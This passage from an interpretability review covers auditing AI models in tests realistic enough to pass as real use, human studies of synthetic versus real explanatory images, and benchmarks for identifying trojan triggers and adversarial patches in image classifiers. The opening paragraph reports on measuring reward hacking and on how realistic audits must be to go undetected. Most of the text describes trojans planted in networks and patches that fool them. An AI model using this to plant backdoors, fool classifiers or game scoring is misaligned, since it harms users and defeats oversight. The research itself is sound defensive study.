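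Using real materials reduces how much the auditor has to invent. Anthropic has released an add-on called Dish, which runs Petri's tests with the system prompt and surrounding software that the target would have in real use. In an earlier experiment on reward hacking (exploiting flaws in how a task is scored), researchers at Anthropic gave the auditor real system prompts, tool definitions and code. In side-by-side comparisons with real use, the share of audits that passed as the real one rose from 4.6% to 32.8%. The rate of reward hacking did not change significantly, which suggests that the less realistic tests had not been badly misleading about this behaviour. But audits that were indistinguishable from real use would pass about half the time, so the improved ones still contained clues that could have affected the result.

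## Do people understand a network better from synthetic or from real examples?

Researchers can easily measure how strongly a synthesised input activates a network, but they need experiments with people to find out whether it helps anyone understand the network. In the best-known experiments, participants study either synthetic images or real photographs, then try to predict how part of an image classifier will respond to other images.

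### Guessing which photograph excites a channel

In *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020) ran the first such test on channels inside a network rather than on its final output. They used GoogLeNet and made the synthetic images with the method from *Feature Visualization*. Participants saw two sets of nine reference images, one on each side of the screen. One set excited a channel strongly, and the other excited it as little as possible. Between the sets were two new photographs, one from each end of the channel's range, and participants had to pick the one that excited the channel strongly. The reference images were synthetic in some trials and ImageNet photographs in others.

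Borowski and colleagues included the photographs only as a simple baseline. In the first experiment, with ten participants, people chose correctly 82% of the time with synthetic references and 92% of the time with photographs. Guessing would give 50%, and people who saw no references did little better than that. The synthetic images helped, but they led to more than twice as many mistakes as the photographs. People were also less confident with the synthetic images and took about 3.7 seconds longer to answer correctly.

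A second experiment, with 23 participants, varied the number of references:

| References | Synthetic | Photographs |
|---|---|---|
| One strong image | 64% | 73% |
| Nine strong and nine weak images | 72% | 91% |

People also did better with photographs in the two arrangements not listed here. Experts and lay people performed about equally well, and both did better with photographs. People who saw only channels selected as easy to interpret also did better with photographs, which suggests that the result was not caused by a few badly chosen channels. It is unclear why accuracy with 18 synthetic references was ten percentage points lower than in the first experiment, but photographs did better in both experiments.

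### Did the photographs have an unfair advantage?

The test images in this task were photographs, which may have given photographic references an advantage. If the references show dogs on grass and one of the test images does too, a participant can pick that image without knowing whether the channel responds to the dog or the grass.

Borowski and colleagues reply that explanations should mainly tell people how a network handles natural inputs. Supporters of synthetic images, they add, often present it as an advantage that these images need not look natural, because this is supposed to show more precisely what a channel responds to, yet that precision did not help here as it should have.

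This is a good reply if the goal is to predict responses to ordinary photographs. But it leaves open whether participants had learned what causes the responses, since they could often get the right answer by matching whole scenes.

Reviewers and audiences raised similar doubts, which led to a second study. In *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?*, Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021) asked people to predict the effect of an intervention. They took a photograph that strongly activated a GoogLeNet channel and made two copies, one with a square patch placed where it reduced the activation most and the other with the patch placed where it reduced the activation least. Participants had to choose the copy that activated the channel more. Because both copies came from the same photograph, a general resemblance to the references was no longer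 much help.

Five groups of 50 crowdworkers each saw a different type of reference:

| References | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 60% |
| Nine synthetic images | 67% |
| Nine photographs, nine partly blurred photographs, or a mixture of photographs and synthetic images | 66% to 67% |

Only the group without references differed significantly from the others. Even that group did better than chance, probably because people can guess which parts of a photograph matter. Always choosing the copy that left the main object uncovered would have been correct about 63% of the time. Two of the researchers who designed the task scored only one to six points higher than the crowdworkers, so carelessness alone doesn't explain the low scores.

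Photographs no longer helped more than synthetic images in this task, which is consistent with scene matching having contributed to their advantage in the earlier one. However, the synthetic images didn't help more than photographs either, although this task should have suited them if they isolate causes. The margins of error for the groups were three to five points, so the experiment could have missed a real difference of about five points in either direction, which is most of the benefit of having references at all. A square patch is also a crude intervention because it may cover only part of a feature, or several features at once.

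Neither experiment included matched pairs that would test the original worry, such as a dog on a carpet and an empty lawn. Given that pair, people who had learned from the references that the channel responds to snouts should choose the dog.

### Newer networks and harder questions

In *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023) tested whether networks larger or newer than GoogLeNet, then almost ten years old, are easier to understand. They reused the task with two different photographs on nine networks. The networks had 6.8 million to 89 million weights and were trained on about one million to 400 million images. More than 1,900 crowdworkers gave over 130,000 answers, of which 76,000 passed all the quality checks.

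With photographs as references, accuracy was around 80% for every network, and none of the newer networks was easier to understand than GoogLeNet. Synthetic images were again less helpful than photographs for every network, even a version of the classifier ResNet-50 trained to resist adversarial examples. Searches on such a network produce less meaningless noise, so its synthetic images should be more helpful. They did help people significantly more than those from the ordinary ResNet-50, but still far less than photographs did.

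Some of the synthetic images may have been worse than they needed to be. Researchers had developed the method mostly on GoogLeNet, and Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel could adapt only the most important settings to each network. This can't explain the results for GoogLeNet itself.

They then made the task harder for two of the networks by replacing the photographs with the most extreme activations with test images from around the 99th percentile. Such an image still causes an unusually strong response, but in a collection of 1.2 million photographs, about 12,000 would excite the channel more. Accuracy fell almost to chance with synthetic references and also fell sharply with photographs. People had apparently learned what excites a channel most, but much less about how it responds to everything else. Both types of reference came from the extremes, so this is a weakness of showing only extreme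 examples, whether real or synthetic.

Another weakness of the two-photograph task is that participants can solve it by elimination, as Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026) point out in *Capability ≠ Interpretability*. If corn appears among the images that excite a channel least, a participant can reject a test photograph of corn without knowing what the channel detects. To measure this effect, the researchers replaced the strongly activating references with photographs from the exact middle of the ranking, which contain almost no information about the channel. Participants would have scored 50% by guessing, but they scored 60.0% for ResNet-50 and 53.6% for a vision transformer.

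This makes comparisons between networks unreliable. In the 2023 study, ResNet-50 seemed slightly easier to understand than the transformer, with 83% against 80%. But the transformer is about 27 points above its new baseline, while ResNet-50 is about 23 points above its own.

Elimination may also have widened the gap between real and synthetic references, since a photograph of corn is probably easier to rule out than a synthetic pattern. But it can't account for the whole gap, because photographs still did better by nine points in Borowski's trials where people saw one strong reference and had no weak ones to eliminate.

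Colin and colleagues therefore replaced the choice between two images with two other tests. In one, participants click on the part of a new photograph where they think a feature is present. In the other, they describe the feature in their own words. The features came from sparse autoencoders, which made them more likely than neurons to have a single meaning. The researchers analysed answers from 377 people about six vision transformers. On the clicking test, where guessing would score 50, a transformer trained on labelled images scored 86. Four foundation models of similar size, which are trained on very large collections and used as the basis for many other systems, scored between 71 and 80.

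These results agree with the 2023 finding that better performance doesn't make a network easier to understand, although six networks are too few to establish a general pattern. Participants' confidence was a poor guide to their accuracy. They were most confident about the features of DINOv2, which had the lowest score on the clicking test. This is another reason to be cautious about studies that only ask people to rate generated explanations.

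### Do better synthetic images close the gap?

All the synthetic images that did worse than photographs came from the method in *Feature Visualization* or a close adaptation of it. Fel and colleagues suggest that these images did badly because they looked unrealistic and because people saw them without any other explanation. Their own method, MACO, makes more natural-looking images, which helped people more than older synthetic images did. But the experiment had no group that saw photographs, so it can't show whether better priors are enough for synthetic images to match photographs. Fel and colleagues also acknowledge that a realistic image isn't necessarily a good explanation.

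Görgün, Schiele and Fischer (2025) report a further improvement in *VITAL*. Their method optimises an image so that its activations in several layers have roughly the same distribution as those of real reference images, instead of maximising an activation. For neurons inside the network, it gives more weight to activations that contribute to the chosen neuron. If the neuron detects beaks, for example, this is meant to keep out the grass that appears in many photographs of birds.

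Görgün and colleagues used the covered-photograph task to test VITAL on 42 people. For neurons inside ResNet-50, people were right 95.2% of the time with VITAL, 88.9% with MACO and 87.3% with the ordinary Fourier method. These percentages are consistent with 126 answers per method, which would make VITAL's lead over MACO eight answers. The test covered only nine neurons inside ResNet-50.

VITAL's 95% is not directly comparable with the 92% that Borowski and colleagues found for photographs, because the tasks were different. Even scores from similar tasks are hard to compare. The ordinary Fourier method scored 87% here and 67% in the 2021 study, so the choice of network, neurons and photographs evidently makes a large difference. Only an experiment that includes both VITAL images and photographs could show which are more helpful.

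In another part of the VITAL study, 58 people rated how well synthetic images matched the photographs that most activated a neuron. VITAL's images got much better ratings than MACO's. But the ratings measure resemblance to the photographs, and someone who has the photographs could look at them instead. VITAL also needs real images to make its own, so it loses some of the independence from existing data that is one of the main reasons for synthesising images.

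There is even less evidence about images made with diffusion models. For *DEXTER*, 100 crowdworkers compared images generated by DEXTER and DiffExplainer with photographs in which a heatmap marked the important areas. They more often saw a similarity in meaning or context with DEXTER's images, and in shape, texture or colour with DiffExplainer's. Both sets of images were synthetic, and the crowdworkers did not have to predict what the classifier would do. The EnergyDPS and ProDG studies also asked people to judge explanations, not to predict responses.

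None of these studies from 2025 and 2026 measured whether modern synthetic images help people predict a network's responses better than photographs do. The older results remain the best evidence, but they can't answer the question for images that look very different from the ones people saw in 2020.

### Showing both kinds together

Researchers can use both kinds of example together. *Feature Visualization* shows synthetic images beside photographs. The photographs are easy to recognise, while the synthetic image might show which of their shared features matters. MAIA, the automated agent, did better with both real and generated images than with either alone, but that doesn't show that people would.

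The only direct test of combining real and synthetic examples on people is the mixed condition in the 2021 study. Participants in that group saw five photographs and four synthetic images, and they did no better than those who saw nine of one kind. This is weak evidence against combining them, because no type of reference helped much in that task. Borowski and colleagues proposed testing combinations in the original task, where references make a much larger difference.

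More recent work doesn't fill this gap. In the experiments by Colin and colleagues, every participant saw a MACO image, nine photographs and nine heatmaps showing where the feature was active. With this material, people often found the feature in new photographs, but no group saw only part of the material, so we can't tell how much the synthetic image contributed. A simple test would be to remove the MACO image for half of the participants.

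### Predicting responses and finding faults

These experiments treat understanding as the ability to predict. *Identifying Interpretable Visual Features in Artificial and Biological Neural Systems* (2023) defends this approach by arguing that many natural concepts have no exact definition, so it is better to measure whether people find a feature interpretable than to define interpretability first. The result then depends on what the experiment asks people to do.

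A recent review, *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), distinguishes two measures. The first, explanation utility, is the improvement in people's predictions:

$$P(\text{correct prediction} \mid \text{explanation}) - P(\text{correct prediction} \mid \text{no explanation}).$$

In Borowski's first experiment, synthetic images improved people's scores by roughly 32 percentage points and photographs by roughly 42, assuming that people without references scored about 50%. In the covered-photograph task of 2021, both improved scores by about seven points. None of the prediction experiments tested the second measure, debugging utility, which is the increase in the probability that someone finds and repairs an error in the network.

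The examples that best help people predict a network's responses may not be the most useful for other purposes. Suppose a channel responds to dogs and also to a rare type of road sign. Photographs of dogs would help people predict nearly all of its responses to ordinary images. A synthetic image that revealed the road sign would hardly improve those predictions, but it could be much more useful to someone deciding whether the network is safe to use in a car. Poor results in a prediction task neither rule out this kind of usefulness nor provide evidence for it.

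*Do Users Benefit From Interpretable Vision?* (Sixt, Schuessler and colleagues, 2022) came closer to measuring it by asking 240 people which attributes a classifier relied on. The images showed two invented animals made of blocks, Peeky and Stretchy, which differed in the position of their legs. The researchers made colour and block shape partly predictive of the animal so that the classifier would learn to use them too.

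Because a program drew the animals, the researchers could change one attribute at a time and measure its real influence. Changing the position of the legs reversed 41.7% of the classifier's decisions, compared with 7.1% for the colour and 3.9% for the shape of the blocks. Changing the background reversed 2.6%, but in no consistent direction. The researchers could therefore check whether participants' answers were correct, which is not possible in a study that only collects favourable or unfavourable ratings.

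One group saw a plain grid of 50 existing images, sorted by how strongly the classifier predicted each animal. Another saw synthetic counterfactuals. The classifier was an invertible network, which can turn an image into a code and any code back into an image. The researchers could therefore make the counterfactuals by moving an image's code along the classifier's weights, as MoPaDi does. A third group saw concepts that a program had found, illustrated with highlighted parts of existing images.

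Overall, the synthetic counterfactuals worked about as well as the grid of real images. They helped people identify some attributes more accurately, while the concept explanations did worse than the grid. The grid left room for improvement, since participants in an earlier test with 50 people had struggled to find both biases with it. This comparison differs from Borowski's in its synthetic images as well as its aim. Each counterfactual showed a gradual change to one image, which makes it easier to see what the classifier responds to than a set of unrelated synthetic patterns would.

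Sixt and colleagues also found in pilot studies that people would approve a classifier for use even when they knew it was biased. Asking people whether they trust a network is therefore a poor way to test whether they have found its faults.

Their biases were present throughout the dataset, so an attentive person could in principle have spotted them in the grid. Existing images are at a greater disadvantage when none of them contains the feature that causes the fault. This was the case in the survey by Casper and colleagues, who asked people to identify trojan triggers from synthesised images.

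## Can synthesised inputs reveal flaws that no dataset contains?

Testing whether an explanation has exposed a flaw in a network is hard when nobody knows what flaws the network has. Casper and colleagues avoided this problem by using trojans. They knew which trigger caused each wrong output, so they could mark every answer as right or wrong. Trojans are also a reasonable stand-in for unknown flaws, because ordinary test images rarely reveal either.

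The test material was a ResNet-50 classifier with 12 trojans:

| Type | Triggers and wrong outputs | How often the trigger worked |
|---|---|---|
| Patch | Smiley emoji: bullfrog; clownfish: albatross; green star on a wallet: orangutan; strawberry on a red wolf: goose | 92% to 98% |
| Style | Jaguar: vizsla (a breed of dog); elephant skin: ice cream; jelly beans on a piggy bank: ruler; wood grain on a ladle: capuchin monkey | 82% to 100% |
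| Natural feature | Fork: cicada; apple: bucket; sandwich: mobile phone; doughnut: spoonbill | 31% to 43% |

A patch trigger is a small picture that can appear anywhere in the photograph. A style trigger changes the look of the whole photograph, so that a piggy bank might seem to be made of jelly beans. A natural-feature trigger is an object already in the scene, which makes it the most realistic of the three. Half of the patch and style trojans work on only one class of image.

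Trojans are probably easier to find than accidental flaws, because the link between a trojan's trigger and the wrong output tends to be unusually strong. Finding trojans therefore doesn't show that a method can find accidental flaws.

### Attribution maps against an edge detector

Someone looking for an unknown trojan wouldn't have photographs that contain its trigger, but Casper and colleagues gave attribution methods this advantage. They added the patch triggers to 100 photographs and applied 16 attribution methods to the ResNet-50 and to an older type of network, VGG-19. They then measured how closely each attribution map correlated with a mask that was 1 inside the trigger and 0 elsewhere. For comparison, they used an edge detector, which marks outlines without using the classifier.

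Only occlusion, which covers one part of the image at a time and records how the output changes, consistently beat the edge detector. Five other methods, including LIME, did somewhat better than the edge detector on average.

This measure is strict, though. The triggers were 64 pixels wide, in images 224 pixels wide. A map that marked a tenth of the trigger's pixels and nothing else would have a correlation of only about 0.3, even though it would show a person exactly where to look. No people took part in this half of the study, so its results can't be compared directly with those for synthesised images, which people judged.

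### Patches that fool the classifier

Casper and colleagues tested seven existing synthesis methods and two new ones. Four of the existing methods were versions of feature visualisation. TABOR was designed to reconstruct small triggers, and another method optimised the pixels of a patch directly. The method introduced in *Robust Feature-Level Adversaries are Interpretability Tools* (Casper, Nadeau and colleagues, 2021) was the most successful of the seven on average.

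A feature-level adversary is an adversarial example whose changes a person can see and describe, unlike a faint speckle. The method searches for a change $\delta$ to the internal activations of BigGAN, the generator of realistic objects, so that the resulting patch makes a classifier $C$ give a chosen wrong output $y$:

$$\min_{\delta}\ \mathbb{E}_{x,t,l}\Bigl[L\bigl(C(A(x,\delta,t,l)),\,y\bigr)\Bigr] + R(\delta).$$

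$A$ places the patch in photograph $x$ at position $l$ after a random transformation $t$, such as resizing. $L$ is small when the classifier gives output $y$, and $R$ penalises noisy patches. The search averages over many photographs, positions and transformations, so it favours robust patches, meaning ones that work almost anywhere.

A patch can make a classifier output "fly" simply by depicting a fly, much as RLPO ended up drawing tigers. To discourage this, the 2021 study's method included optional extra penalties that favoured realistic patches resembling a specific class other than the target. The synthetic patches had a much stronger effect than adding an object of the target class to the scene. When the researchers used real photographs of the target class as patches, that class received an average probability of only 0.0024. Ten of the best synthetic patches still averaged 0.31 after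 the researchers printed them and photographed them beside everyday objects.

One of the two new methods retrains the generator so that it produces a whole range of such patches. The other is SNAFUE, which Casper, Hariharan and Hadfield-Menell (2022) describe in *Diagnostics for Deep Neural Networks with Automated Copy/Paste Attacks*. SNAFUE uses synthetic patches to search for natural ones:

1. It synthesises ten feature-level patches for a chosen wrong output.
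2. It runs them and 265,457 existing images through the network and compares their activations in the last hidden layer.
3. It takes the 300 existing images most similar to any synthetic patch, leaving out those that the network already associates with the target class.
4. It pastes each of these into 50 photographs and keeps the ten that raise the target's probability most.

The user sees only existing pictures, which are easier to describe than synthetic ones, but each combination of a picture and a photograph is new. However, SNAFUE depends on a dataset again, so it can't return a trigger that is missing from its collection. It may also miss one that is there. When the researchers added the four patch triggers to the collection, SNAFUE put the correct one in its top ten only twice.

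### What 1,000 people recognised

Each synthesis method produced 100 images per trojan, and the researchers kept the ten that best met the method's objective. Each method's images went to a different group of 100 people, and a tenth group saw the images from all nine methods together. For each trojan, participants chose the trigger from eight options, so random guessing would be correct 12.5% of the time.

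No single method helped people choose correctly more than half the time. The best were SNAFUE, both types of feature-level adversary, and one version of feature visualisation, which draws the image with a small network that computes each pixel's colour from its position. This favours smooth shapes. TABOR and the two Fourier versions of feature visualisation did worst. The Fourier method also made the synthetic images that were less helpful than photographs in Borowski's experiments, so its poor results there may be weak evidence about other ways of synthesising images.

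The task was easier than a real search in two ways. The methods were given the wrong output to target, whereas an auditor might have to examine all 1,000 classes. Participants also chose from a list, so an image that resembled the correct option slightly more than the others could look like a success even if nobody would have named the trigger unprompted. Casper and colleagues suspect this happened with some of TABOR's images, which were essentially noise.

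Images of neurons inside the network were less helpful than images of the output for the wrong class. The researchers chose these neurons by doubling the activation of each neuron in the last hidden layer and keeping the ten that most increased the output for the wrong class. They give two likely reasons why the images helped less. The network may recognise a trigger by a pattern across several neurons, which no single neuron's image shows, and many of the chosen neurons respond to things unrelated to the trigger.

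The way they chose the neurons may also have contributed. They used ordinary photographs, and doubling an activation of zero has no effect, so a neuron that becomes active only when the smiley emoji appears would not have been among the ten. The software also sometimes failed to produce an image of an inner neuron, and participants saw a grey square instead.

The group that saw the images from all nine methods did best, but not by a statistically significant margin. Casper and colleagues argue that methods with different priors can make up for each other's failures, and they recommend using several. But the combined group had up to nine times as many images to look at, so the experiment doesn't separate the benefit of using several methods from the benefit of seeing more images.

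None of the methods worked for style trojans. *Rethinking the Reverse-engineering of Trojan Triggers* (2022) suggests a reason. Many reconstruction methods assume that a trigger is small or takes a fixed form in the pixels, but some triggers look different in every image. For example, wood grain on a ladle follows the ladle's shape, so there is no single patch to recover. The paper's method instead looks for a regularity in the network's internal activations. With ten clean images per class, it reduced the success rate of the trojans it targeted to 0.26%. However, removing a trojan this way does not necessarily show a person what triggers it.

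### The 2024 competition

*The SaTML 2024 CNN Interpretability Competition* (Casper, Yun and colleagues, 2024) reports on a competition based on the same network. One challenge was to beat the benchmark's best survey score of 49%. RFLA-Gen2, an improved version of the method that retrains a generator, set a new record. Across the benchmark and the competition, several methods helped people recognise the patch and natural-feature triggers, but style triggers remained hard to recognise.

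The other challenge was to identify four secret natural-feature triggers using any method. This was closer to a real search because there was no list of options. The triggers were a spoon, a carrot, a chair and a potted plant, which made the network output "lawn mower", "drum", "coho salmon" and "punching bag".

| Entry | What it produces | Secret triggers identified | Wrong guesses |
|---|---|---|---|
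| RFLA-Gen2 | Patches from a retrained generator | 4 | None |
| TextCAVs | Words | 4 | None |
| Prototype Generation | Images optimised pixel by pixel | 3 | Christmas tree for potted plant |
| FEUD | Patches redrawn by a diffusion model | 3 | Basket for carrot |
| SNAFUE | Existing images | 1 | Barrel for carrot, white dog for chair, boxing gloves for potted plant |

SNAFUE's guesses of a barrel for "drum" and boxing gloves for "punching bag" suggest that it found things related to the wrong output instead of the trigger. Prototype Generation had a similar problem. Its original version maximised the class score, which tended to show the ordinary features of the class and hide the trojan. To counter this, a later version changed the objective and rewarded varied images, but the problem didn't disappear completely. This matters for accidental flaws too, because a search for the strongest response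 to "drum" will usually find drums.

FEUD first optimises a patch, then uses CLIP to describe it and a diffusion model to redraw it to match the description. Casper and colleagues considered its images the most realistic in the competition, but it rendered a carrot as a basket.

TextCAVs equalled the best result without synthesising any images. It adapts TCAV by converting a concept's name, rather than a set of pictures, into a direction in the network's activations. A language model supplied the names, and the method searched for concepts that influenced the wrong output more in the network with trojans than in an ordinary one. RFLA-Gen2 also used an ordinary network for comparison. Having one is a big advantage in a competition about trojans, but someone investigating an accidental flaw rarely has a similar network known to lack it.

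### Detecting a trojan without identifying its trigger

Explanations might be useful even if they only show that something is wrong with a network. Denain and Steinhardt (2022) tested this in *Auditing Visualizations* by comparing 24 anomalous ResNet-50 networks with 12 normal ones. They used four attribution methods and one synthesis method, caricatures. The caricature of a photograph $x$ is the synthetic image

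$$x^{*} = \arg\max_{x'}\ f(x') \cdot f(x),$$

where $f$ gives the activations of one layer. It exaggerates whatever the layer detected in the photograph.

For each photograph, they calculated an anomaly score for the suspect network's caricature or attribution map:

$$A = \frac{\text{average distance from the 12 normal networks' images}}{\text{average distance among the 12 normal networks' images}}.$$

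If a suspect's caricature is typically 0.6 away from the normal networks' caricatures, and those are typically 0.4 away from each other, the score is 1.5. A method counted as detecting an anomaly if the suspect's average score over 50 photographs was higher than every normal network's average.

All five methods detected most of the anomalies that noticeably reduced ordinary accuracy, such as training on very noisy images. They did much worse on subtle ones:

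| Anomaly | Networks | Caricatures | Integrated Gradients | Guided Backpropagation | Grad-CAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trojan | 6 | 6 | 1 | 4 | 3 |
| Class number written in the corner of some or all training images | 4 | 1 | 4 | 2 | 1 |
| One class missing from training | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Faces blurred in training | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Guided Grad-CAM, the remaining attribution method, had the same results as Grad-CAM. The caricatures detected all six trojans, although the 50 photographs were ImageNet images without added triggers. Synthesised images can therefore show traces of a trojan even when the data don't contain its trigger. But the caricatures didn't show what the trigger was, and they detected only five of the six trojans with one of the two alternative distance measures.

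Denain and Steinhardt then tested whether the anomaly score was higher for images with the trigger than without it. With attribution maps, the score was higher in 94% to 100% of pairs. With caricatures, it was higher in 37% to 93%, depending on the layer and the network. Chance would give 50%. The attribution result can be consistent with the edge-detector test, because a map can differ clearly from a normal network's map without matching the outline of the trigger. Denain and Steinhardt designed their tests to be easy, so the failures are stronger evidence than the successes. In practice, few people would have 12 normal copies of a network for comparison.

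TrojAI, a US intelligence research programme on trojans, provides larger-scale evidence. In its final report, *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence*, Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues (2026) consider trigger inversion arguably the most successful approach in the programme's detection contests, especially as the networks became larger. Trigger inversion is a form of synthesis because it searches for an input pattern that brings out the trojan's behaviour. The main alternative, which looks for statistical irregularities in the weights, is faster but became much less effective on large networks.

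The detectors only had to estimate whether a network had a trojan, so their success doesn't show that a person would have recognised the patterns they found. Methods that worked for images also often failed for text. According to the report, traditional detection methods are computationally infeasible for today's large language models. This is consistent with EPO and MAEM failing to recover arbitrary codes and longer passwords.

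### Flaws that nobody planted

The TrojAI researchers also optimised patches to fool classifiers of traffic signs, some with trojans and some without. When a small patch worked more than 80% of the time on a classifier with a trojan, and the sign was of a class that the trojan affected, the patch produced the same wrong label as the planted trigger in 73% of cases. Most of these patches also looked like the trigger, so the search had largely rediscovered it.

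After the researchers set these cases aside, patches worked about equally well on both groups of classifiers. None of the remaining small patches worked more than 80% of the time, whereas planted triggers almost always worked. The untampered classifiers therefore had real weaknesses, but patches exploited them less reliably than triggers exploited planted ones. The content of the patch mattered, since nearly all small patches showing random noise or an unfamiliar sign worked less than 10% of the time.

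These weaknesses could in principle cause false alarms. In most of the contests, at least half of the teams' best detectors wrongly flagged between 4% and 14% of the untampered networks. Reese and colleagues didn't establish that these weaknesses caused those errors, and they found that the patches did not appear to distort the contest results.

In *Prototype Generation*, Tagade and Rumbelow (2023) tried to predict which ordinary images a classifier will get wrong, which a patch that fools it doesn't necessarily reveal. The method they introduced, later used in the competition, applies activation maximisation directly to pixels, with a smoothness penalty and random transformations. They chose the strength of the transformations to make the network's activations for the result closely resemble its average activations for real photographs of the class. In an untampered ResNet-18, this similarity,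 measured as the average rank correlation across layers, was 0.54 for the synthetic images, 0.50 for individual photographs of the same class and 0.41 for photographs of other classes.

The image for "academic gown" showed a light-skinned face. Tagade and Rumbelow predicted that the network would recognise gowns less often on people with darker skin. They tested this on 50 photographs of each group from the internet. Accuracy was 72.5% for lighter-skinned people and 60% for darker-skinned people. With samples this small, chance alone would produce a difference this large almost one time in five, so the evidence is weak.

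Their other prediction has better support. The image for "mortarboard", the flat graduation cap, showed much less of a face than the one for "academic gown". They therefore expected the network to mistake a mortarboard for a gown when the picture included a face. Accuracy on mortarboards was 92.3% without a face and 70.5% with one, and the average probability of "academic gown" rose from 0.05 to 0.25.

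In both cases, the synthetic image suggested a specific hypothesis that could then be tested on ordinary photographs. But Tagade and Rumbelow also found that lighter-skinned people were over-represented in ImageNet's training photographs. Someone who looked closely at existing data could have suspected the bias without synthesis, as with the bridge error that DiG-IN found in CLIP.

Unusual combinations of objects are a better case for synthesis, because few datasets contain them. In a 2021 study, Casper and colleagues synthesised patches that made an untampered ResNet-50 classify bees as flies. The patches contained coloured circles, which suggested that the network associated colourful balls near a bee with "fly". To test this, they pasted a photograph of a traffic light into a photograph of a bee. The network gave "bee" a probability of 55% before the change and "fly" 97% after it. This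 test matters because a synthetic patch may fool a network through some detail that people don't notice, and a traffic light is unlikely to contain the same detail. However, the published examples are the six most successful of 50 photographs, and people had to guess which objects to try.

SNAFUE automates that guess. Casper and colleagues knew of nine earlier ImageNet examples in which pasting one natural image into another had fooled a classifier, and they used SNAFUE to find successful patches for all nine. It also found many new examples. Adding a cat to a photograph of an envelope tended to make the network output "carton", and adding a young child to a tandem bicycle made it output "tricycle". These errors probably reflect what appeared together in the training photographs. Others seem to come from a loose visual resemblance, as when black and white birds led to "killer whale" and red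 cars led to "fiddler crab".

The broadest test covered 5,000 pairs of classes that the network already tended to confuse. Of 50,000 patches, 6.9% fooled the network at least half the time. The figure was 10.4% for patches cut from photographs of the target class, which is unsurprising because a picture that contains part of a carton may reasonably count as a carton. In all but one of the pairs, at least one patch fooled the network on at least one photograph, though this is less impressive given that each pair allowed 500 combinations of patch and photograph.

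SNAFUE mostly failed for classes that don't resemble each other. The researchers tried to make the network classify ten types of clothing as ten traffic-related objects, because a car that mistook a pedestrian for something else could be dangerous. The synthetic patches usually worked on more than half of the photographs, but only one of the 1,000 natural patches did. The search may have missed natural patches that would have worked. Or the synthetic patches may have relied on patterns that no real object has, in which case they revealed a way to attack the network but not a mistake it would make on an ordinary street.

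## Does the sample show the network or the generator?

A synthesised input is a compromise between the network under study and the prior that keeps the input recognisable. Grass in a picture of a bird may come from either one. If the picture contains nothing strange, the network may not respond to strange features, or the generator may be unable to produce them. This ambiguity is probably the most serious objection to explaining networks with generated inputs, and an example with only two numbers can demonstrate it.

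### Two weights and a prior

Suppose that an input consists of two numbers, $x_1$ and $x_2$, and a unit computes $3x_1 + x_2$. In natural inputs, both numbers average zero and follow independent bell curves, the first with a variance of 0.01 and the second with a variance of 1. This means that $x_1$ is usually within about 0.1 of zero and $x_2$ within about 1. Someone who wants an input with a high activation that is also reasonably probable would maximise

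$$w^{T}x - \tfrac{1}{2}x^{T}\Sigma^{-1}x = 3x_1 + x_2 - \tfrac{1}{2}\left(\frac{x_1^2}{0.01} + x_2^2\right),$$

where $w = (3, 1)$ holds the weights and $\Sigma$ the variances. Setting the derivatives to zero gives $3 - 100x_1 = 0$ and $1 - x_2 = 0$, so the solution is

$$x^{*} = \Sigma w = (0.03,\ 1).$$

The unit is three times as sensitive to $x_1$ as to $x_2$, but $x_1$ is almost absent from the result. A unit with weights $(-3, 1)$ would give $(-0.03, 1)$. If the numbers were the strengths of two visual features, the two pictures would look the same, even though the units respond to the first feature in opposite ways.

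Giving the prior less weight doesn't solve this. If we multiply the prior term by $\lambda$, the solution becomes $\Sigma w / \lambda$, which has a different size but the same proportions. A prior with equal variances would give a solution with the same proportions as the weights, 3 to 1.

The opposite error is also possible. Suppose the weights are $(1, 0)$, both variances are 1 and the two features have a correlation of 0.9. Then $\Sigma w = (1, 0.9)$, so the second feature is almost as prominent as the first even though its weight is 0. In the same way, a generator can add grass to a picture of a bird even if the unit responds only to the bird.

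The solution $(0.03, 1)$ still describes the unit's behaviour on ordinary data well. In natural inputs, $x_1$ typically changes the activation by only 0.3 and $x_2$ by 1. The activation of $x^{*}$ is 1.09, and the average natural input with that activation is exactly $(0.03, 1)$. With a perfect prior, the search therefore finds what someone could have found by averaging real examples. However, the result does not show what would happen if $x_1$ ever reached 1.

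### Noise or a convincing picture

The search tends to end in noise if the prior is weak, but a strong prior produces convincing pictures that may hide the odd behaviour an auditor is looking for. A prior of medium strength can cause some of both problems.

*Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) 2.0* lists a version of this question among the field's open problems. When a synthesised image contains an artefact, it is unclear whether the artefact comes from the synthesis or reflects something the network has learned. The manifesto suggests using better generators, such as diffusion models, but notes that even these don't guarantee artefact-free images. A better generator can also make its own contribution harder to notice, because the whole image looks plausible.

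The manifesto also suggests using a reference picture for methods in which a decoder reconstructs a known photograph from a layer's activations. A separate model with the same type of decoder reconstructs the photograph without using the classifier's activations. If this reference is sharp and the picture from the classifier's activations is not, the classifier has probably discarded the missing detail. If both have the same blur, the decoder is the more likely cause. The manifesto describes this comparison as tedious for lay users and difficult to apply beyond autoencoders. The comparison also needs an original photograph, so it doesn't suit a search that starts from noise.

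In an article published by the AI Accelerator Institute, a practitioner at the drug company AstraZeneca argues more bluntly that GANs and diffusion models are black boxes too, so a user who explains another network with one can't tell how much of the result came from the generator. COLIN, the method the article offers instead, uses no generator and alternates between blurring an image and optimising it. When the practitioner used it to turn a goldfish into a tiger shark, the face became shark-like but the fish stayed gold. The classifier's developers had randomly varied the colours of its training photographs, so it had apparently learned to ignore colour. A generator trained on photographs of sharks would probably have drawn a grey one, hiding the fact that the classifier ignored colour.

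However, COLIN's results depend heavily on the classifier. With one network the goldfish hardly changed, and with another, strange patterns spread into the background. Blurring is also a prior, though it is much simpler than a generator.

### True to the model or true to the data?

A similar dispute exists over attribution methods. *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (Chen, Janizek and colleagues, 2020) examines Shapley values, which SHAP uses to divide a prediction among the input's features. The calculation compares predictions with and without each feature, so it needs a value to replace the missing feature.

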